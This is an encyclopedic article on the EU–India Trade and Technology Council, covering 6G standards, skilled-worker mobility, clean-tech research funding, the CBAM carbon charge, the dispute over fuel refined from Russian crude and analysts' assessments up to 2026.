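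Standards let a phone from one maker work on another maker's network. Companies whose patented inventions become part of a standard can also collect fees from everyone who uses it. Europe's two big network suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia, were selling 5G equipment to Indian operators and had a strong interest in India following the same rules as other countries. India had earlier promoted its own variant, 5Gi, and manufacturers would have had to adapt their products for that one country. 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile standards, resolved this in 2022 by merging 5Gi into its global specifications. India wanted more influence over the next generation, 6G, and had published a plan for it in March 2023.

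Both sides also had a security motive. Many European governments had restricted the Chinese supplier Huawei, and India had left Chinese companies out of its 5G trials. Vestager called for "secure, trustworthy connectivity" in the European Commission's press release of 16 May, though neither that release nor the joint statement mentions Chinese suppliers.

The clearest result was an MoU between the Bharat 6G Alliance, which brings together Indian companies and researchers, and its European counterpart, the 6G Smart Networks and Services Industry Association. The TTC's ministers welcomed it in February 2025. The two bodies are to align their research priorities and work on trusted networks and resilient supply chains. The timing is sensible, since engineers are still working out the 6G standards and the industry expects the first commercial networks around 2030. The ministers also repeated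 their 2023 promise on telecoms standards, this time specifying global ones. That fits European suppliers' wish to avoid another India-specific standard like 5Gi.

Common standards do not guarantee easy market access, because India requires manufacturers to have telecoms equipment tested and certified under its own rules before they sell it. In 2026 companies were still asking the two sides to align their certification systems and shorten the "long approval timelines", according to *EU TTC Business Forum Key Takeaways*.

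In 2021, before the TTC existed, the EU and India launched a Connectivity Partnership covering transport, energy, digital networks and the movement of people, including joint work in other countries, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs. The TTC's first working group, whose title included digital connectivity, was the natural place to carry out the partnership's digital work.

OrissaPost reported that, the day after the 2023 meeting, the ministry said the two sides had also agreed to identify connectivity projects they could carry out together in third countries. The best-known plan to follow was the India–Middle East–Europe Economic Corridor, announced at the G20 summit in September 2023. It includes data cables, railways and energy links, but it was not a product of the TTC, since it also involves the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

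### Skills and talent

At the opening of the 2023 meeting, Vestager called the shortage of skilled people "one of the hard barriers" to both sides' strategies. Agence Europe reported her saying that even with enough money and raw materials, "if you don't have the people, nothing will happen". The EEAS's *EU and India Host First Tech Business Forum in New Delhi* (2026) cites an EU target of 20 million specialists in information and communications technology. The EU had about 9.4 million in 2022. India trains large numbers of engineers and has long sought easier access to foreign labour markets for them. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, one of the Indian ministers at the meeting, was also responsible for skill development.

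The two sides cautiously promised to "work towards" closing the digital skills gap, "explore" mutual recognition of certifications and "make progress" on exchanges of talent. Recognition would let an Indian network engineer use a qualification in Europe without taking a second course or exam. It is hard to arrange because many bodies award certificates, and employers and national authorities decide which ones to accept. The Commission's press release did not mention mutual recognition. In February 2025 ministers again agreed only to explore it, but they also promised to promote "legal pathways" for skilled professionals.

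That promise has since led to a pilot European Legal Gateway Office in India. The EU and India signed an MoU on mobility at their January 2026 summit, and Jaishankar and Virkkunen launched the office in February, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs. The office gives Indian workers a single place to get information about jobs and entry requirements in the EU, starting with the information and communications technology sector. It cannot issue visas, and workers still have to apply to an individual member state, because EU law lets each one decide how many workers to admit from outside the Union.

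## Trade and clean technology, the disputes of the day and the reception

The TTC's working groups on clean technology and trade took up less of the 2023 joint statement than the digital group did. Clean technology has since received the council's largest known research budget, about €60 million. The trade group had the harder subjects, including the EU's carbon charge on imports, which India opposed. The most public argument of 16 May 2023 was about fuel made from Russian oil, which the Commission's press release on the meeting did not mention.

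### Clean technology

The two sides chose to focus on renewable and low-carbon hydrogen, batteries for electric vehicles, and standards. The tasks they set their officials only partly matched these areas. According to Daily Excelsior, the work would start with joint projects on treating wastewater and go on to making energy and hydrogen from waste. They would also study gaps in efforts against marine plastic, share knowledge on recovering raw materials from old batteries, and develop common standards.

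Wastewater was an easy place to start because European and Indian researchers had already worked on it together, and the remaining task was to bring their technologies to market. The two sides had cooperated on clean energy and climate since 2016, as ORF pointed out, so the TTC was partly a new forum for existing work.

In its press release, the Commission promised "pre-normative research", the measuring and testing that engineers do before anyone writes a standard. If European and Indian laboratories test car chargers differently, for example, a manufacturer may have to pay for two sets of tests on the same charger. In January 2024 Indian experts trained at the Commission's electric vehicle laboratory in Ispra, Italy, and the two sides later held a workshop on charging at a research institute in Pune.

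Funding came at the second TTC meeting, in February 2025, when ministers agreed on joint calls for research proposals on battery recycling, marine plastic litter and making hydrogen from waste. According to EEAS, the total of about €60 million was to come from Horizon Europe and matching Indian contributions. That is roughly twelve times the budget of GANANA, the supercomputing project, and India committed in advance to paying a share. In July 2026 the two sides agreed to set up an innovation hub for charging technology and testing, 1848 reported.

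### Value chains, market access and the WTO

The trade group's brief in 2023 was to make supply chains more resilient, settle complaints about market access, exchange information on how each side screens foreign investment, and discuss the World Trade Organization. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, officials would agree on general principles before choosing which supply chains to work on.

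By February 2025 they had chosen food, clean technology and active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect. India makes a large share of the world's generic medicines but buys many of these ingredients from China. For medicines, they planned to map weak points in supply and set up early warnings of shortages.

There were also small results on market access. India had moved to approve the sale of several EU plant products, and the EU had added some Indian fish and shellfish farms to its list of approved suppliers. The TTC suited such cases well because they required decisions from food safety authorities rather than tariff concessions. On investment screening, ministers only "noted" that officials had exchanged best practices.

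The two sides promised to work together on WTO issues while they were opponents in a case there. The EU had challenged India's import duties on information technology products, including mobile phones, and a WTO panel had largely sided with the EU in April 2023. India appealed that December to an appeals body that had no members, which left the case unresolved. In 2025 the ministers nevertheless recognised "the importance of a functioning dispute settlement system".

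### The carbon border charge

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, aluminium, cement and certain other goods. The charge follows the carbon price EU producers already pay, so that imports do not undercut them. According to the Europe India Chamber of Commerce, India objected that the EU was dragging environmental issues into trade and making it harder for Indian companies to sell in Europe.

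CBAM has no fixed rate, although ORF wrote that the charge would be a 35% tariff and the risk analysis company RANE put it at up to 35%. The cost depends on each product's emissions and the EU's carbon price, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. India therefore has a reason to set its own carbon price, which would keep some of the money in the country. It had published a draft plan for a carbon credit market in March 2023.

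The EU published the CBAM law on the day of the TTC meeting. Marchal reported that India had made a late request for a passage on the subject. In the final text, the two sides promised to "intensify their engagement to address the issues that emerge" in carrying out carbon border measures. This gave India little more than a mention, since the wording concerns how the charge would work in practice and takes the charge itself as settled.

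Goyal was conciliatory in public. "Between friends, it is always good to talk," he told the press, according to Agence Europe, adding that he was sure the EU did not intend to create a barrier to trade. He also said there was a long time left to find solutions. Importers would have to report emissions from October 2023 but would pay the charge only on goods imported from 2026. Dombrovskis replied that the EU had taken care to respect WTO rules by applying the same carbon price to imports as to its own producers, The Hindu reported.

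The Indian government may have been less relaxed than Goyal sounded. According to RANE, Reuters reported the same day that India was planning a WTO complaint against CBAM. The ministers agreed that the TTC was the right place to discuss the matter, although it had no power to change an EU law.

The 2025 statement was more specific. It named CBAM and acknowledged the difficulties for small and medium-sized companies, which both sides agreed to "continue addressing". A small Indian foundry may have to measure and document its emissions much as a large steelmaker does, but it has fewer sales to spread the cost over.

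The charge has applied since January 2026, and India did not win an exemption in the trade agreement concluded that month. The Indian government says the EU did promise to extend to India any flexibility it grants another country. IMPRI, an Indian think tank, still lists CBAM among the differences that could raise costs for exporters, especially small ones.

### Fuel made from Russian crude

On the morning of the meeting, Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, called for action against fuels that Indian refineries made from Russian crude and sold to Europe. In the Financial Times' *EU urged to crack down on imports of Indian fuels* (2023), he called the trade "certainly a circumvention of sanctions". But he was content for India to buy the crude itself cheaply, because Russia then earned less. The G7 countries and the EU had capped the price at which their companies could ship or insure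 Russian oil.

India's imports of Russian oil rose from 1.7 million barrels in January 2022 to 63.3 million in April 2023, by which time Russia supplied more than a third of India's imported oil. India's exports of refined products to the EU rose from 1.1 million to 7.4 million barrels a month over the same period. Borrell gave these figures on his EEAS blog soon after the meeting, in a post titled *Some clarifications on the circumvention of EU sanctions against Russia*.

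At the press conference after the TTC meeting, a journalist asked Jaishankar about Borrell's remarks. The Wire quotes him as saying he did not "see the basis" for the question. He said Russian crude that had been "substantially transformed" in a third country no longer counted as Russian, and urged the journalist to look at Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on trade sanctions against Russia.

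The argument rests on customs rules. When a product is made in more than one country, its origin is normally the country where the last substantial processing took place. Russian crude that is only shipped through India or stored there remains Russian, but refining it in India turns it into a different product, such as diesel, whose origin is Indian. The EU had banned imports of seaborne crude and refined products that originated in Russia or came from there, so the ban did not cover diesel refined in India from Russian crude.

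The European Commission had given the same interpretation in June 2022. Under its guidance, still in place in the August 2023 edition of *Oil Imports* (2023), fuel refined in a third country from Russian crude "would not be subject to the sanctions". Jaishankar was therefore right about the law as it stood, but Borrell's complaint was about its purpose, since European money was still helping to pay for Russian oil.

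Vestager tried to calm the dispute. She said there was "no doubt about the legal basis of the sanctions" and that the EU would discuss the matter with India as a friend, with an extended hand and not a pointed finger. Her remark about the legal basis could be read as agreeing with Jaishankar or as defending the EU, and the ambiguity was probably useful.

Accounts differ on whether Borrell attended the press conference. The Wire reports that he added "I echo that" after Vestager spoke. NDTV, using a syndicated report, says that he attended the TTC talks but not the press conference, and that Vestager answered in his place. The Hindu names only Vestager and Dombrovskis on the European side. Borrell was probably absent, and The Wire may have attributed a remark by Dombrovskis to him.

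Borrell had told the Financial Times that he would raise the matter with Jaishankar that day. The official account of their meeting, the EEAS's *India* (2023), covers Ukraine, Black Sea grain exports and cyber security, but not oil. In his blog post Borrell accepted that the refined products counted as Indian and that nobody could blame the Indian government. He wrote that the responsibility lay with the European companies that bought them, and that EU governments should deal with those companies.

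### What the EU did about it

In July 2025, the EU's eighteenth package of sanctions banned imports of refined products made from Russian crude in any third country except five partners, including the United States and Britain, according to EU4Moldova's *EU adopts 18th package of economic and individual measures*. Jaishankar's argument no longer worked, because the rule now depended on where the crude came from rather than where it was refined.

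The package also directly froze the European assets of an Indian company, the Vadinar refinery in Gujarat, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds nearly 50%, as the Warsaw research institute OSW reported in *A blow to budget revenues* (2025). This went further than Borrell's 2023 proposal to act against European buyers.

The import ban took effect on 21 January 2026. The European Commission's *Import Ban on Refined Products Obtained from Russian Crude Oil* (2026) tells importers to take extra care with shipments from India, Turkey and China. A refinery that uses Russian crude can still sell to the EU in two cases:

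- It processes Russian and other crude on separate production lines and can prove that the fuel came from a line without Russian oil.
- It has only one line, but neither received nor processed Russian crude there in the 60 days before the shipment.

The Commission does not let a refinery rely on a calculation that enough of its total crude was non-Russian to cover its exports to Europe, because European buyers would still be supporting purchases of Russian oil.

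The ban seems to have changed what Europe buys more than what India buys. *Assessing the Closure of the EU's Refining Loophole* (Katinas, Hilgenstock and Risinger, 2026) estimates that Indian exports to the EU of fuel made from Russian crude fell by 97% between the second half of 2025 and February–April 2026. The estimate assumes that each refinery mixes all its crude evenly, so that if 40% of the crude is Russian, 40% of the exported fuel is too.

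The same six Indian refineries cut their intake of Russian crude by only 28%, and Katinas and colleagues attribute the cut mainly to American sanctions on Russian oil companies. Jamnagar, the world's largest refinery, has separate distillation units, so it can refine Russian crude for other markets and still supply Europe with fuel made from other oil.

The wider relationship improved despite the dispute. Six days after the ban took effect, EU and Indian leaders announced that they had concluded their trade negotiations.

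### Data protection

A quieter disagreement concerned personal data. During the meeting, the EU questioned whether India's draft data protection law would protect people as well as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Digital Watch's *EU and India kick off first Trade and Technology Council meeting*. This matters to India's large outsourcing industry because the GDPR lets companies send personal data freely only to countries whose protection the Commission has formally judged adequate. Transfers to other countries need extra safeguards, usually special contracts.

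The draft also raised a problem for data leaving India. The government had dropped its strictest demands that companies keep data in the country, but it would still decide which foreign countries could receive the data.

The evidence that the EU raised this on 16 May is fairly weak. Digital Watch, which drew on a report by the Brussels news site Euractiv, names no official and quotes only Smriti Parsheera, an Indian researcher who told Euractiv that the TTC could open the way to negotiations on data flows. The Commission's press release does not mention the draft law. But the doubts are plausible, because similar ones persisted after India passed the law in August 2023.

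In February 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, blocked a request by the European Investment Bank to send contact details to India and a few other countries. It cited insufficient assurances of privacy (Sur, 2025, *EU data watchdog blocks EIB data transfer to India, citing privacy concerns*), although contact details are not the most sensitive kind of data.

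### The participants and the press

Jaishankar called the meeting a "significant milestone" in the partnership, according to Udayavani's *First Trade Tech Council meet 'significant milestone' in India-EU ties* (2023). He expected the TTC to become the main forum for exchanges that lead to decisions by governments and companies. Goyal hoped it would help make the relationship "the defining partnership of the 21st Century". Dombrovskis sounded more impatient and asked for the political will to deliver "positive results without delay".

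Much of the press was more interested in oil. Cyprus Mail's *Borrell urges EU to crack down on imports of Indian fuels* (2023) led with Borrell's interview. The Tribune led with Jaishankar's reply and mentioned the TTC only towards the end, where it listed Ashwini Vaishnaw instead of Rajeev Chandrasekhar as a participant. The Hindu opened with the carbon charge.

Specialist and agency reports gave a different picture. Research Professional News' *EU-India Trade and Technology Council supports R&D ties* was about joint research, and one ANI story led with the statement's single sentence on AI. On the eve of the meeting, Agence Europe had summed up the statement with a headline about leaving "more problematic issues aside". The headline was fair, though India did get the carbon charge into the text.

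### The analysts

The earliest assessments were the most favourable, because the TTC had produced little to judge so far. Ankita Dutta, writing for ORF in 2023, called the TTC a "welcome step" and treated the meeting as a blueprint for the working groups. RANE expected shared worries about China to keep the two sides talking, but thought a trade agreement would be slow and difficult. In January 2024 the European Parliamentary Research Service mostly described the TTC's plans and named the WTO case and CBAM as remaining problems.

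Karthik Nachiappan, of the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, was much more critical. In his November 2024 brief *EU-India Trade and Technology Council*, he wrote that the council "has not been placed on a path to deliver on its objectives". He argued that a common interest in depending less on China could not by itself produce cooperation, that the two sides disagreed about how to store and process data, and that companies had too small a role. He proposed starting joint projects first and letting them narrow the differences over regulation.

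Rajat Kathuria and Amaia Sánchez-Cacicedo reached a similar view in a May 2025 paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. They described turning the TTC's intentions into results as "a work in progress" and called the division into three working groups artificial, because the main disagreements cut across them. European companies worry, for instance, that India does not enforce intellectual property rights strongly enough, which affects research on chips and batteries as much as trade. Europeans also fear that sensitive technology sent to India could end up in Russia or Iran.

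In Institut Montaigne's *How to Leverage the EU-India Partnership*, Sánchez-Cacicedo had already compared the TTC unfavourably with the technology initiative that India and the United States launched in 2022. That initiative came under both countries' national security councils, which gave it more weight inside government. Her point about organisation is a good one, but she also wrote that US–India relations were "moving forward steadily". In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly because India was buying Russian oil.

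Nachiappan gave his first verdict at a low point, when ministers had not met for almost eighteen months. The joint research calls, the supercomputing project and the agreement between the two 6G industry groups all followed within four months. In September 2025, in *The EU-India Trade and Technology Council*, he still judged that the council "has underperformed", though he thought stronger political will might change that. An arrangement on electronic signatures followed in January 2026, and by November the two sides had completed talks on India joining Horizon Europe. All of these are the kind of practical projects he had asked for.

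Later events have given more support to his complaint about companies. The two sides did not promise a business forum until January 2026, and IMPRI still sees a gap between commitments and outcomes, with several initiatives that have not moved beyond dialogue, negotiation or pilot projects.

### The trade agreement

The biggest change in the relationship since 2023 is the trade agreement concluded on 27 January 2026. The EU and India had begun negotiating in 2007, given up in 2013 and started again in 2022. Once it enters into force, the agreement will remove or reduce tariffs on almost 97% of the EU's goods exports to India by value. RANE correctly predicted that separate talks on trade, investment and geographical indications would make it easier to finish at least one of them. Officials were still discussing the investment agreement in November 2026.

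Nobody appears to credit the TTC with the trade agreement, which the two sides negotiated separately. The council may have helped a little by bringing the trade ministers together and settling some complaints about food exports. Goyal and Dombrovskis met in Brussels the day before the May 2023 TTC meeting and agreed on steps to speed up the trade talks. American tariffs probably did more, since they gave both sides a strong reason to find other markets.

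Analysts mostly expected progress on a trade agreement to affect the TTC rather than the reverse. Nachiappan warned in 2025 that the lack of an agreement could undermine the TTC, and Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo reported that many people considered an agreement essential to the TTC's progress.
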